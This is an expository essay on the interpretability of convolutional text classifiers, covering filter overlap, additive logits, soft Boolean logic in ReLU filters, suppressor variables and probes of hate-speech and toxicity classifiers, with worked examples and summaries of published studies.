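⟨F_1, F_2⟩ = Σ_n a_n k_n

Here a_n is the inner product of the input with a copy of itself shifted by n positions, and k_n is the inner product of the two filters after shifting one by n. Orthogonality makes k_0 zero but leaves the other terms. In simulations with random inputs and filters, Belmekki and colleagues adjusted pairs of filters towards orthogonality. The feature maps became less similar in 61% to 92% of runs, depending on filter length and training method, and more similar in the rest. A stricter penalty, on overlap at every shift, reduced the similarity in every run.

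In text, features can be statistically dependent even if their feature maps never overlap. For example, a filter for "happy" and a filter for "birthday" differ in meaning and never respond at the same position, so their feature maps are orthogonal, with an inner product of zero. But max-pooling discards positions, and the two pooled features will tend to be high in the same texts.

Orthogonal filters can also respond to the same words. Suppose one filter has weights of 1 for "idiot" and 1 for "thanks", and another has weights of 1 and −1. Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, but both respond to "idiot". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same geometry in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They start with two neurons that each respond to one property and rotate their directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both properties, although the directions are still at right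 angles and no information is lost.

The angle between two filters can change without changing what the network computes. If we double the first number in every word vector and halve the matching filter weights, all n-gram scores stay the same. But the two filters above, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the cosine between them goes from 0 to −0.6. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes this point about neural networks in general, and treats the overlap between directions as dependent on how one chooses to measure the space.

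Conversely, filters that are far from orthogonal may detect different things. If one filter's weights are the negative of another's, their cosine is −1. But after max-pooling, one feature reflects the most positive n-gram in a review and the other the most negative, and a review can contain both. Shi and colleagues give a similar example in which a single number h stores two properties, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each property is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, applying ReLU to h and to −h recovers about 95% of the variation in each, compared with 50% for the best linear method. The ReLU method fails only when both properties are present and cancel out.

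The angles also depend on how much room a network has and how it was trained, not only on correlations in the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the compressed record had 200 numbers, related words had clustered directions. With 800, the clustering was weaker, but a penalty on large weights brought it back. In a smaller experiment with 12 correlated inputs, a network with room for 12 directions made them all orthogonal, although the inputs were as correlated as before.

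### What the output layer settles

Kim's design guarantees only one kind of independence, additivity. The logit is Σ_j w_j p_j + c, so setting feature j to zero lowers it by w_j p_j, whatever values the other features take. Setting several features to zero lowers it by the sum of their separate amounts. This holds for any filters, including two identical ones, so additivity doesn't guarantee any of the other three properties. With more than two categories, additivity holds for each category's logit.

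The probability is different, because the formula that produces it is a curve. These are the effects of removing features from "you idiot":

| Features removed | Logit | Probability | Fall in logit | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 0.97 | | |
| A | −0.5 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.59 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.15 |
| A and B | −2.5 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.89 |

In the logit, the features' separate effects of 4 and 2 add up to 6, the effect of removing both. In the probability, removing each feature separately takes away 0.59 and 0.15, which add up to about 0.75, but removing both takes away 0.89. The interaction, about 0.15, comes entirely from the shape of the curve, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Removing B alone does little because the text is still well inside the abusive range.

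Even the sign of this interaction depends on the text's logit before anything is removed. If the constant were −6 instead of −2.5, "you idiot" would have a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.50. Removing A would lower the probability by 0.48, removing B by 0.38, and removing both by only 0.50, much less than the sum of the separate drops. An interaction measured in probabilities is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a link between two filters.

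Readers who find logits unintuitive can use odds instead, which also describe the effects exactly. The odds of "abusive" against "harmless" are e^logit, about 33 to 1 here. Removing A divides the odds by e^4, or about 55, and removing B divides them by e^2, or about 7. Removing both divides them by the product of these factors, e^6, or about 403.

An additive contribution also needs a reference point. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a constant to one term of a sum and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. In the toy network, A contributes 4 to "you idiot" and B contributes 2 relative to zero. Relative to their averages over the four texts, A contributes 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3, B contributes 1, and the constant becomes −0.5. The total is still 3.5. Zero is a natural reference here because ReLU outputs it whenever a filter's pattern is absent, but many trained filters may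 almost never output zero.

Features' contributions to the logit no longer simply add up when another non-linear layer follows the pooling. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(A + B − 3) and outputs 1 for "you idiot". Removing A, B or both lowers the output to 0, so each feature has an effect of 1 on its own, but their joint effect is also 1 rather than 2. Jacovi and colleagues observe that non-linear layers make it much harder to say how each feature contributes to each class. Dhamdhere and colleagues' network had such a layer, which is why they needed conductance to measure a filter's importance. A recurrent layer, as in the CNN-GRU classifier, also breaks additivity, because its gates multiply some values by numbers computed from others.

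### Why the words still interact

Additive features do not make words additive, because the non-linear steps between words and features remain. The bias and ReLU can make a filter work like a logical "and". This is what filter A would output with different biases, given slot scores of 2 for "you" and 3 for "idiot":

| Bias | "you" alone | "idiot" alone | "you idiot" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
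| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With no bias, the effects of the two words add. With a bias of −1, each word has some effect alone, but the pair has more effect than the sum of the two, because the network subtracts 1 only once for the pair. With a bias of −3, only the pair has any effect. A filter can therefore act as a stricter or more lenient "and", and the same filter can be strict for some pairs of words and lenient for others with higher slot scores.

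The rule is exact when every input is either 0 or 1. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) states that a ReLU unit computes "and" for k inputs if each has a weight of 1 and the bias is −(k − 1). A negative slot score adds a logical "not". For example, the negative score for the word "not" in slot 2 kept "is not good" from scoring high on a positive filter.

Training does produce biases of this kind, at least on artificial problems. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas. Among first-layer units that raised the output, the average bias was −0.61 when the formula consisted of "and" clauses, and 0.008 when it was one long "or". The biases for "and" were mostly weaker than the exact rule requires, so Adler and colleagues call the result soft Boolean logic. Their inputs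 were lists of zeros and ones. Real word vectors would give many middling slot scores, so the logic would probably be softer still.

A plain sum without a bias is only a rough "or", since two inputs make it twice as large as one. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) states that no single ReLU unit can compute an exact "or" of several inputs. With two words, the unit must output 1 when either or both are present. Adding the second word to the first must therefore change nothing, so the second word's weight must be 0, and by the same argument so must the first's. The bias must then be 1, which makes the unit output 1 even when neither word is present.

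Max-pooling supplies the missing "or", because a filter's feature is high if any position matches well, and further matches add nothing. For this reason, *FINN* (2016), a system for running networks whose activations have only two values, computes max-pooling with a Boolean "or". With graded scores, the "or" is graded too, so if the best match disappears, the feature falls to the second-best score.

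Together, these steps make a filter a soft version of a rule such as "somewhere in the text, 'you' comes directly before 'idiot' or 'fool'". In *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, Libovický (2019) also interprets max-pooling as "there exists". Libovický tried treating the slots of wide filters as joined by "and", then by "or", and concluded that neither was entirely correct. This fits the table, where whether a filter acts like "and" or "or" depends on the bias and the particular words.

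The toy network shows the effect on word-level explanations. Replacing "you" with a blank in "you idiot" lowers the logit by 4. Replacing "idiot" lowers it by 6, because both filters lose their match. Replacing both words also lowers it by 6. The two separate effects add up to 10 because they count the 4 points from filter A twice.

In "an idiot and a fool" the error goes the other way. Only B is above zero, and either insult is enough to keep it at 2. Replacing one insult with a blank therefore changes nothing, while replacing both lowers the logit by 2. Someone testing the words one at a time would conclude that neither insult mattered. Shapley values and interaction scores are meant to handle such cases, but the output layer cannot prevent them, even if it adds up the features exactly.

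### Reading output weights

The output weights determine what each feature adds to the trained network's output. If the features are correlated, the weights are not a reliable guide to how strongly a kind of phrase indicates abuse, which is one thing people often want to learn from them. Correlated inputs make regression coefficients hard to interpret for the same reason.

In the extreme case of the two shifted insult detectors, the features are always equal, so only the sum of their output weights affects the logit. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same logit for every text as weights of 5 and −3, but the −3 makes one insult detector appear to be evidence that a text is harmless. A training penalty on squared weights would favour 1 and 1, but nothing in the texts would.

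Features that merely resemble each other cause a milder form of the problem. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three variables, then replaced one of them with a closely related variable. The typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the correct explanation.

A model can even give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to correct the reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example in which one input is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover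 the signal perfectly, although the second input contains none of it.

Text length could play the same role as age in a convolutional classifier. A longer text contains more n-grams, so each filter's highest score tends to be higher. A filter that responds to common words would mostly measure length, and might get a negative weight that corrects the other features' scores for length. Its n-grams would then look like signs that a text is harmless, even if long texts were as likely to be abusive as short ones. This filter would be correlated with the others but not redundant, since removing it would make the predictions worse.

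One remedy, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) attributes to Haufe and colleagues, is to report each feature's covariance with the output instead of its weight. In the signal-and-noise example, this correctly gives the noise input a value of zero. In the toy network, A has twice the output weight of B, but both have a covariance of 2 with the logit over the four texts. B's covariance is higher than its weight alone would make it because A tends to be high when B is. Covariance therefore shows which features accompany a high logit, but not what the network does with them, which the weights describe.

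Ayers and colleagues tried to limit the problem during training by penalizing the largest positive correlation between any two filters of the same width. The penalty compares the filters' scores n-gram by n-gram, so it can miss two filters that respond to different n-grams in the same texts. They then estimated the features' effects on the real outcomes with a linear regression, which requires that no feature is an exact combination of others and that the features do not interact.

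The output weights and the regression broadly agreed on which features mattered most in the Weibo network, but they agreed less well in the consumer complaints network. There, two filters had the same output weight, 0.77, but estimated effects of 0.01 and 0.15, and a third with a weight of 0.75 had an estimated effect of 0.32. Ayers and colleagues attribute the difference in size between the Weibo weights and estimated effects largely to the network's S-shaped output, whereas the regression is linear. That could shrink all the estimates, but it does not explain why filters with nearly equal weights have such unequal effects. Correlated features might explain this, as might overfitting, since the network learned its weights on the training texts and the regression used the test texts. Distinguishing between these explanations would first require measuring how strongly the filters' features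 correlate.

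## How much do filters overlap in trained networks?

Gong and Ji (2018) made the most direct measurement of filter overlap in *What Does a TextCNN Learn?* They trained a network to sort questions into six types by the answer required, such as a person, location or number. The network was trained on 5,452 questions from TREC, a standard dataset, and correctly classified 92.4% of 500 test questions.

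The network is deeper than Kim's. It has a separate branch for each of the widths 3, 4 and 5, and each branch has two convolutional layers of 64 filters, which makes six groups of 64 filters. In each branch, the first layer feeds into the second, and only the second layer's output is max-pooled.

### Counting correlated pairs

Gong and Ji took every n-gram in the dataset, ran it through each filter of the matching length and recorded the output after ReLU. A first-layer filter of width 3 covers three words. A second-layer filter of width 3 covers three neighbouring first-layer positions, and therefore five words. Each filter ends up with a long list of numbers, one per n-gram, and r is the correlation between the lists of two filters in the same group. A group of 64 filters has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, so each layer has 6,048. These are the numbers of pairs with r above 0.6:

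| Layer | Width 3 | Width 4 | Width 5 | Total | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 41 | 90 | 165 | 2.7% |
| Second | 610 | 313 | 331 | 1,254 | 20.7% |

Two filters with an r of 0.6 are well short of duplicates, since each accounts for only 36% of the variance in the other (0.6² = 0.36). Gong and Ji also show a pair with r = 0.94, and those two filters respond to similar n-grams. The 21% are therefore filters that overlap, but most of them may not be interchangeable.

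No r was clearly negative, probably because of ReLU. If two filters each respond to 5% of n-grams, always with the same strength but never to the same ones, their correlation is only about −0.05. An r near zero can therefore mean either that two filters are unrelated or that they never respond together.

A network like Kim's has only one layer, which reads words directly, like the first layer here, and feeds the classifier, like the second. It is unclear which of the two layers is the better guide to such a network. Gong and Ji suggest that the second layer might be redundant enough to work with fewer filters, but they did not try removing any. The second layer's filters could also be more correlated because its windows are longer, since a window of nine words can cover most of a question. But the width-3 group has the shortest windows and the most correlated pairs, so window length cannot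 be the whole explanation.

The counts also leave out pairs of filters with different widths, which make up two thirds of all pairs in each layer, as in Kim's network, where 30,000 of the 44,850 pairs combine different widths. A filter of width 3 and one of width 4 could both respond to "you idiot", and comparing only filters of the same width would not reveal it. Gong and Ji also did not correlate the pooled features, which matter more for explaining decisions and can rise together even when the filters respond to different n-grams.

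### Filters that connect two others

Gong and Ji call a filter a bridge between two others if its correlation with each is above 0.4 and their correlation with each other is below 0.1. In the first layer, filter 48 responds to questions such as "Who appointed the", filter 28 responds to phrases such as "How many months", and the correlation between them is 0.001. Filter 14 is a bridge between them. It responds to both "How many hostages" and "Who lives at", and its correlation is 0.48 with filter 48 and 0.57 with filter 28.

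They count 42 bridges in the first layer and 1,642 in the second, of which 1,212 are in the width-3 group. Since that group has only 64 filters, the count must include each filter once for every pair it connects. A group has about 125,000 possible combinations of a filter and a pair it could connect, so even 1,212 is about 1% of them.

Bridges show that counting correlated pairs can miss overlap spread across several filters. Filters 28 and 48 are almost uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with filter 14 can be added, giving 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.55. A weighted sum of the two would therefore reproduce 55% of the variance in filter 14, although neither correlation reaches 0.6. A filter that was the exact sum of four uncorrelated filters of equal variance would be completely redundant, yet it would correlate at only 0.5 with each of them. Detecting this kind of overlap requires predicting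 each filter from all the others together.

### Labelling filters by three n-grams

Gong and Ji also tested whether filters specialise in question types. They labelled a filter with a question type if the three questions containing its highest-scoring n-grams were all of that type, and "other" if they were not. The "other" label went to 95 of the 192 filters in the first layer and 51 of the 192 in the second. Gong and Ji conclude that the filters have learned a division of labour.

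The preference for particular types is real. If the six types were equally common, three random questions would share a type once in 36 times, so about five filters per layer would be labelled instead of 97 and 141. But the test is too weak to show that a labelled filter responds to only one type. For example, the first three n-grams listed for filter 14 all begin "How many", and only the fourth begins "Who". If the list is in order, the test would probably label it a number filter and miss its response to "Who". Grouping a larger set of n-grams by their slot scores, as Jacovi and colleagues did, is more likely to find both patterns.

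A filter's top three n-grams may not be separate pieces of evidence. For example, one filter's top three include "Doodle why did Yankee Doodle" and "in the song Yankee Doodle", which evidently come from the same question.

The correlations also fit poorly with a clean division of filters by question type. In the width-3 group of the second layer, 310 pairs of filters share a question type, and in another 66 pairs both filters are labelled "other". That makes 376 pairs with matching labels, so at least 234 of the 610 pairs with an r above 0.6 join filters with different labels.

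The "other" filters seem to be a mixture. In a second network, trained on film reviews, one responds to a verb followed by a determiner, an adjective and a noun, as in "defuses this provocative theme". Another responds to kinds of drama. Gong and Ji could not say what many of the rest do.

### Penalising correlation during training

The penalty that Ayers and colleagues put on the largest positive correlation in their Weibo censorship network is a term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

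λ · max_{f≠g} max(cor(a_f, a_g), 0)

Here a_f is the list of filter f's activations over all n-grams in all texts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the most correlated pair has a correlation of 0.9 and λ is 3, the penalty adds 2.7 to the loss. This is a heavy penalty, since a network that gave every post a probability of one half would have a prediction loss of about 0.69.

As a demonstration, Ayers and colleagues show grids of the correlations between filters with λ at 0, 10 and 50. The network they analysed used λ = 3, which they chose from 0, 1 and 3 based partly on accuracy and partly on how distinct and useful the filters looked. They do not isolate how much the penalty contributed to the result.

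The filters still overlapped a good deal. Ten of the 16 had positive output weights. Ayers and colleagues matched four of these ten to the blacklisted phrase "Wuhan virus", and three more responded to phrases about profiting from national disasters, so seven filters covered two entries of the blacklist.

The top n-grams suggest why the penalty didn't prevent this. One filter responds to the five Chinese characters for "Wuhan Institute of Virology". Another filter of the same width responds to windows that start two characters later, which omit "Wuhan" and include the text that follows, such as "Party Committee". The two filters respond at different positions, so their activations can have a low correlation over n-grams, but a post about the institute's party committee will raise both features. This is a real example of the pattern shown by the shifted insult detectors in the previous section.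 The penalty may even have encouraged it, since shifting a filter is an easy way to lower the correlation.

The four filters have estimated effects on censorship of 0.23, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10. Someone who took the 0.05 to be the effect of mentioning the virology institute would think the mention hardly mattered, but the same phrase also raises the activations of the other three filters.

Reading each feature as a separate cause requires more than the regression's two conditions, that no feature is an exact combination of the others and that the features do not interact. Ayers and colleagues list four further assumptions:

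- The features that reach an evaluator depend only on the text that this evaluator receives.
- Anything else that influences the outcome, including aspects of the text that the network missed, is unrelated to the features.
- Every evaluator has some chance of receiving any combination of features.
- Evaluators receive texts at random.

Ayers and colleagues say the second assumption is particularly hard to check. The fourth also fails on social media, because people choose what to post and where.

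Strong correlation between features makes the estimated effects unreliable even when no feature is an exact combination of the others. When two features correlate at r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). The standard error is 25% larger at r = 0.6 and about three times as large at r = 0.94.

In the Weibo test, the censor's rule violates the assumption that features do not interact. One blacklisted phrase is enough to flag a post, so a second has no further effect. Some blacklist entries, such as "inaction & local government", seem to require two phrases together. The regression can rank the phrases roughly, but it cannot represent the rule that produced the labels.

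### Merging, grouping and thinning filters

Two other papers on text networks treat duplicate filters as unavoidable in the standard design. *Extracting salient features from convolutional discriminative filters* proposes training that maximises the distance between filters. *A Discriminative Convolutional Neural Network with Context-Aware Attention*, by Zhou, Liao and colleagues, also aims for more distinct filters. Neither abstract reports how many filters are duplicates.

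In a one-layer network, an exact duplicate filter is easy to remove after training. Only the sum of the two filters' output weights affects the logit, so either filter can be deleted and its output weight added to the other's. If the filters are only similar, the best replacement leaves an error proportional to the deleted filter's output weight and to the part of its feature that the other filter does not predict. When the two features have a correlation of r = 0.6, that part is still 64% of the deleted feature's variance.

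Lakshmana, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Semantically Coherent and Reusable Kernels in Convolution Neural Nets*, tried to make each filter respond to one meaning. Before training, they grouped n-grams by similarity and assigned one filter to each group. During training, each filter's weights had to be a weighted sum of the n-gram vectors in its group. Word vectors alone gave poor groups because "good" and "bad" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The researchers therefore added positive and negative scores from a sentiment dictionary.

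They scored a filter's coherence by the average distance between its top 50 n-grams, where 1 is the most coherent. On film-review sentences, 48% of their filters scored above 0.6, compared with 7% in a network with Kim's design and the same number of filters. This is some of the best available evidence that mixed filters are common in ordinary text networks. However, the comparison favours the new method because the score uses the same distance they used to form the groups.

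The constraint usually cost some accuracy, and letting a further 25% of filters train freely recovered part of it:

| Task | Kim's design | Coherent filters | With 25% free filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 81.0% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Full film reviews | 90.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Stanford sentiment, five classes | 45.5% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
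| Stanford sentiment, two classes | 86.8% | 83.3% | 84.3% |

Coherent filters can still overlap. For example, Lakshmana and colleagues list "the characters are intriguing" for a filter of width 4 and "a fascinating portrait of a" for one of width 5. Each filter is easy to describe, but the two descriptions would be much the same.

Another way to reduce overlap is to make the weights sparse, so that filters use different inputs. *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations* (Xie, Zhang and Xing, 2017) measures the overlap of two weight vectors as the number of inputs that both use divided by the number that at least one uses. A penalty that only pushed the vectors towards right angles left the overlap at its maximum of 1, because every weight remained non-zero. Adding a penalty that drives weights to zero reduced the overlap. The test used a model that represents newsgroup posts by word frequencies,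 and the two penalties together gave short, separate word lists such as "crime, guns" and "bible, moral".

Those lists are readable because each input was a word. In a convolutional text classifier, each input is one of the 300 numbers in a word vector, and a single number has no clear meaning. Filters that used different numbers could still respond to the same words. Complete separation would also leave each filter in a network of Kim's size only nine weights, because 100 filters of width 3 would have to share 900 inputs. Xie and colleagues did test a convolutional network, but it classified images. Even in the newsgroup model, vectors with different words could cover the same subject. Religion, for example, appears in three vectors, one with "faith, trust", one with "bible, moral" and one whose list includes "christ" and "jews".

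*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) also used image networks, and tied each filter to particular classes. Filters for different classes became nearly orthogonal, but those for the same class stayed highly correlated. The paper's explanation is that their features occur together in images of that class. If text behaves similarly, an abuse classifier with separate "abusive" and "harmless" filters would still have a lot of overlap within each set.

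### Why orthogonal filters are not enough

Many methods for reducing overlap push filters' weight vectors towards being orthogonal, but Belmekki and colleagues proved that this need not make the filters' activations dissimilar. Even in their most successful simulation, activation similarity fell in most runs, by an average of 93%, but rose in the rest by an average of about 14,000%, presumably partly because some pairs' similarity started close to zero.

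Their own penalty applies to the squared overlap at every shift. Two filters can have zero overlap at every shift only if one of them is entirely zero, for the same reason that the product of two non-zero polynomials is never zero. The penalty does not adjust for the size of the weights, so training can lower it by shrinking them. Shrinking the weights also lowers similarity measured as a plain inner product, which may explain much of the near-100% reduction they report in simulations.

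Minimising the penalty before training raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 74.7% to 79.2%. That is a good reason to use it for image recognition, but accuracy is indirect evidence of how distinct the trained features are. Belmekki and colleagues also did not test the penalty on text.

### Superposition as an explanation for mixed filters

Some units in larger networks respond to unrelated things. Researchers often explain this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a certain phrase, not the pooled value of a filter, so I will call it a property to avoid confusion.

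For example, a network can store three properties in two dimensions as directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along one direction gives 1 for its own property and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. If only one property is present, the network can therefore read it exactly. If two are present, each reads as only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. The arrangement works well only when the properties rarely occur together.

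Applied to text, the idea is that a network with 300 filters may need to detect far more than 300 kinds of phrase, so each filter detects several that seldom occur in the same text. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical construction that goes further, in which every pair of inputs can be detected although no unit is dedicated to any one pair. Each unit has a bias of −1 and connections to a random set of inputs, so it responds when any two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of all units connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether that pair is present.

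The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but evidence that training finds such solutions is mixed. Shi and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. The network did better than a baseline that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. This looked like computation in superposition. A 2026 study traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In another 2026 study, with no mixing and an ordinary squared-error loss, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest.

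A simpler explanation for mixed filters in sentiment networks is that the network may merge phrases it can classify without telling them apart. The Yelp filter that responds to both "go wrong" and "was super intriguing" treats both as praise. If no other filter distinguishes the two phrases, nothing later in the network can separate them. This would not be superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that some decoder be able to recover each property. Merging can happen even when the network has enough filters, if the labels make the distinction useless. One could test for it by trying to predict from all the pooled features which of the two phrases a review contains.

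*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, calls superposition a hypothesis and warns that mixed units do not prove it. It cites 2024 work in which mixed units arose even though the network had enough units for every property. Another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), lists other possible causes of mixed units, including correlations in natural data and redundancy caused by dropout.

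Dropout is a plausible cause of overlap in text networks, since Kim used it and so did Gong and Ji. If training drops each feature half the time, a pattern that only one filter detects is lost in half the training steps. If four filters detect it, it is lost in only one step in 16. Training would then favor duplicates even when filters are scarce. It would be easy to test this by comparing filter correlations with and without dropout, but none of these studies did.

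### Splitting a mixed filter

In image networks, a mixed filter, one that responds to unrelated things, can be split without changing what the network computes. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a channel (the image equivalent of a filter) that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two kinds of image activate it through different channels in the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues made two copies of the channel and removed from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other kind of image. A third copy subtracts whatever the first two count twice, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the mixed channels they identified in that layer, the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their own class, and −9% and −21% on the other.

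That method needs class labels and handles two classes at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by clustering the contributions that the previous layer makes to a unit's strongest activations. It then splits the unit into several subunits whose weights add up to the original weights. In the main test, on an image model, a measure of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation rose from 10.5 to 34.1, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

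But splitting units can increase overlap. Bağcı and colleagues treat each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same concept. They note that removing the duplicates would break the exact match with the original network.

In principle the method suits text filters, whose slot scores already show what each word contributes, but max-pooling limits the benefit. Suppose a mixed filter splits into two subfilters, one of which gives "super intriguing" a score of 3 while the other gives "go wrong" a score of 4, and all their other scores are 0. For a review with both phrases, the original filter's pooled value is 4, but pooling the subfilters separately and adding the results gives 7. To preserve the network's output, we have to add the subfilters' scores at each position before pooling, which leaves the same single mixed feature. The split can still show which kind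 of phrase produced the maximum in a given text, which may be enough for an explanation. Neither study tested the method on a convolutional text classifier.

### The missing measurement for abuse classifiers

No known study measures filter overlap in an abusive-language classifier. The evidence from text comes from questions, film reviews and censored posts, and it is unclear how well those figures apply to abuse. An abuse classifier with two categories might have more overlap than a network for six question types, because its labels don't distinguish between kinds of insult. But abuse takes many forms, and detecting them may require varied filters.

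Anyone who has the weights could measure the overlap with little compute. They would compute the pooled features on a large set of unseen comments, correlate every pair, and then predict each feature from all the others to find overlap that the pairwise correlations miss. Repeating this over several training runs would show how much of the result depends on the random starting weights. Including pairs of filters with different widths would be important, because they make up four fifths of the 1.1 million pairs in a network like the one Jigsaw's researchers trained, which has 300 filters at each of five widths.

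## What do filters in abusive-language classifiers detect, and can faulty ones be switched off?

Researchers have examined what the features in abuse classifiers respond to, and one group removed the features that people judged irrelevant. Many features respond to insults. Others respond to quirks of how the tweets were collected, or to insults and mentions of women together. Nobody has measured how much the filters in an abuse classifier overlap.

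### Inside a hate-speech network

Wang (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*, studied a network that sorts tweets into hate speech (5.8% of the data), language that is offensive but not hateful (77.4%), and neither (16.8%). The 24,802 tweets came from a dataset built by searching Twitter for terms in Hatebase, a crowd-sourced lexicon of hate speech. By Wang's count, 24,234 of the tweets contain a Hatebase term, so most of the tweets in the "neither" class must contain one.

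The network is a version of the CNN-GRU classifier from *Detecting hate speech on Twitter using a convolution-GRU based deep neural network* (Zhang, Robinson and Tepper, 2018). Filters score the n-grams, a first max-pooling step shortens the sequence of scores, and a recurrent layer (the GRU) processes the remaining scores in order. A second max-pooling step keeps the highest value of each of the 100 GRU units, and the output layer turns these 100 values into three probabilities.

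Wang examined these 100 units, not the filters. As in Kim's network, each logit is a weighted sum of the pooled values. But the recurrent layer is between the filters and the output, so one unit can combine the outputs of many filters and depend on words from much earlier in the tweet.

Wang retrieved the tweets that most activated each unit and published examples for seven units. One responds to "you" followed by a noun phrase, a common form of insult. Others respond to repeated symbols or to several abusive words in a row. One responds to sports and another to tweets in Dutch, both because of how the dataset was built. "Yankee" is a Hatebase term but also part of a baseball team's name, and "hoe" is Dutch for "how".

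The Dutch unit may well improve predictions on this dataset, even though it looks like a fault. If Dutch tweets containing "hoe" are harmless, a unit that detects Dutch can cancel the score that "hoe" gets in English, as a suppressor variable corrects another input. The unit would probably be useless on tweets collected in some other way.

Several units respond to the same common sexist insult, and none clearly separates sexist uses of it from casual ones. Rarer and more ambiguous slurs do not appear in any unit's top tweets. This suggests that the units overlap, but Wang does not count the units of each kind or correlate their values. Wang also found many units too general or impossible to interpret, so the seven published ones are probably clearer than most.

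### Decisions that depend on one word, or on none

Wang's second probe, occlusion, replaced one word at a time with the marker for unknown words and tracked the class probability. In correctly classified tweets, the words that most affected this probability were mostly ones a person would expect.

The errors were more varied. In many long tweets, especially those wrongly classified as offensive, the decision depended on a single word or pair of words. In other tweets, mostly long or hateful ones, no single word made much difference. One decision depended on a run of words spanning two sentences. Another tweet contained a racial slur, but the network's decision to label it "offensive" depended on the words "those god damn" rather than the slur.

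Wang suggests that when no word seems to matter, convolution may have spread out the signal from the important words. Redundancy could also explain it, as with the two insults in "an idiot and a fool". So could a probability near 1, because removing one word barely changes it. Occluding words in pairs and recording logits would help to separate these explanations. The unknown-word marker is also not a true blank, because its random word vector adds random slot scores.

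### Putting every word into one sentence

In the third probe, Wang put each word in the dataset into the sentence "they call you [word]" and kept those for which the network answered "hate speech". After Wang removed words found in fewer than two distinct tweets and words with non-alphabetical characters, 101 terms remained. Of these, 26 are Hatebase terms or their plurals:

| | Found | Recall | Recall of random words |
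|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase terms | 13 of 182 | 7.1% | 1.05% |
| Plurals of Hatebase terms | 13 of 91 | 14.3% | 1.06% |
| Both together | 26 of 273 | 9.5% | 1.04% |
| Tweets with a Hatebase term | 1,453 of 24,234 | 6.0% | 1.21% |

The probe does about nine times better than chance but misses nine tenths of the lexicon. Some of those misses are desirable, because people often use the most common Hatebase terms casually, and a network that treated them all as hate speech would make many mistakes. The probe may do better on plurals because the dataset defines hate speech as language aimed at a group.

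The other terms include hashtags, slang spellings such as "boutta" (about to), and words such as "waffle" and "lactose". Wang notes that the slang spellings are neutral but often appear with hate terms in the data, and concludes that the network is biased against some written dialects. That is plausible, although at least one of the spellings, "deze", is also Dutch for "these".

A bigger problem is that Wang tested each word in only one sentence. Wang chose "they call you" as more neutral than "you are", but this network has a unit that responds to "you" plus a noun phrase. The sentence may therefore have supplied part of the evidence for an insult, whichever noun was tested. Repeating the test with a sentence that lacks "you" would show how much the original wording contributed.

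### Identity terms and the training data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced a similar association to word counts. Working at Jigsaw, they trained convolutional networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, about 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives 38% for "homosexual" and 11% for "black", which is close to the overall rate of 9.6%. A filter that scored "gay" highly would therefore have reduced the training error. Dixon and colleagues say their networks could in principle learn to tell from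 context when the word is harmless, but had too few examples to do so.

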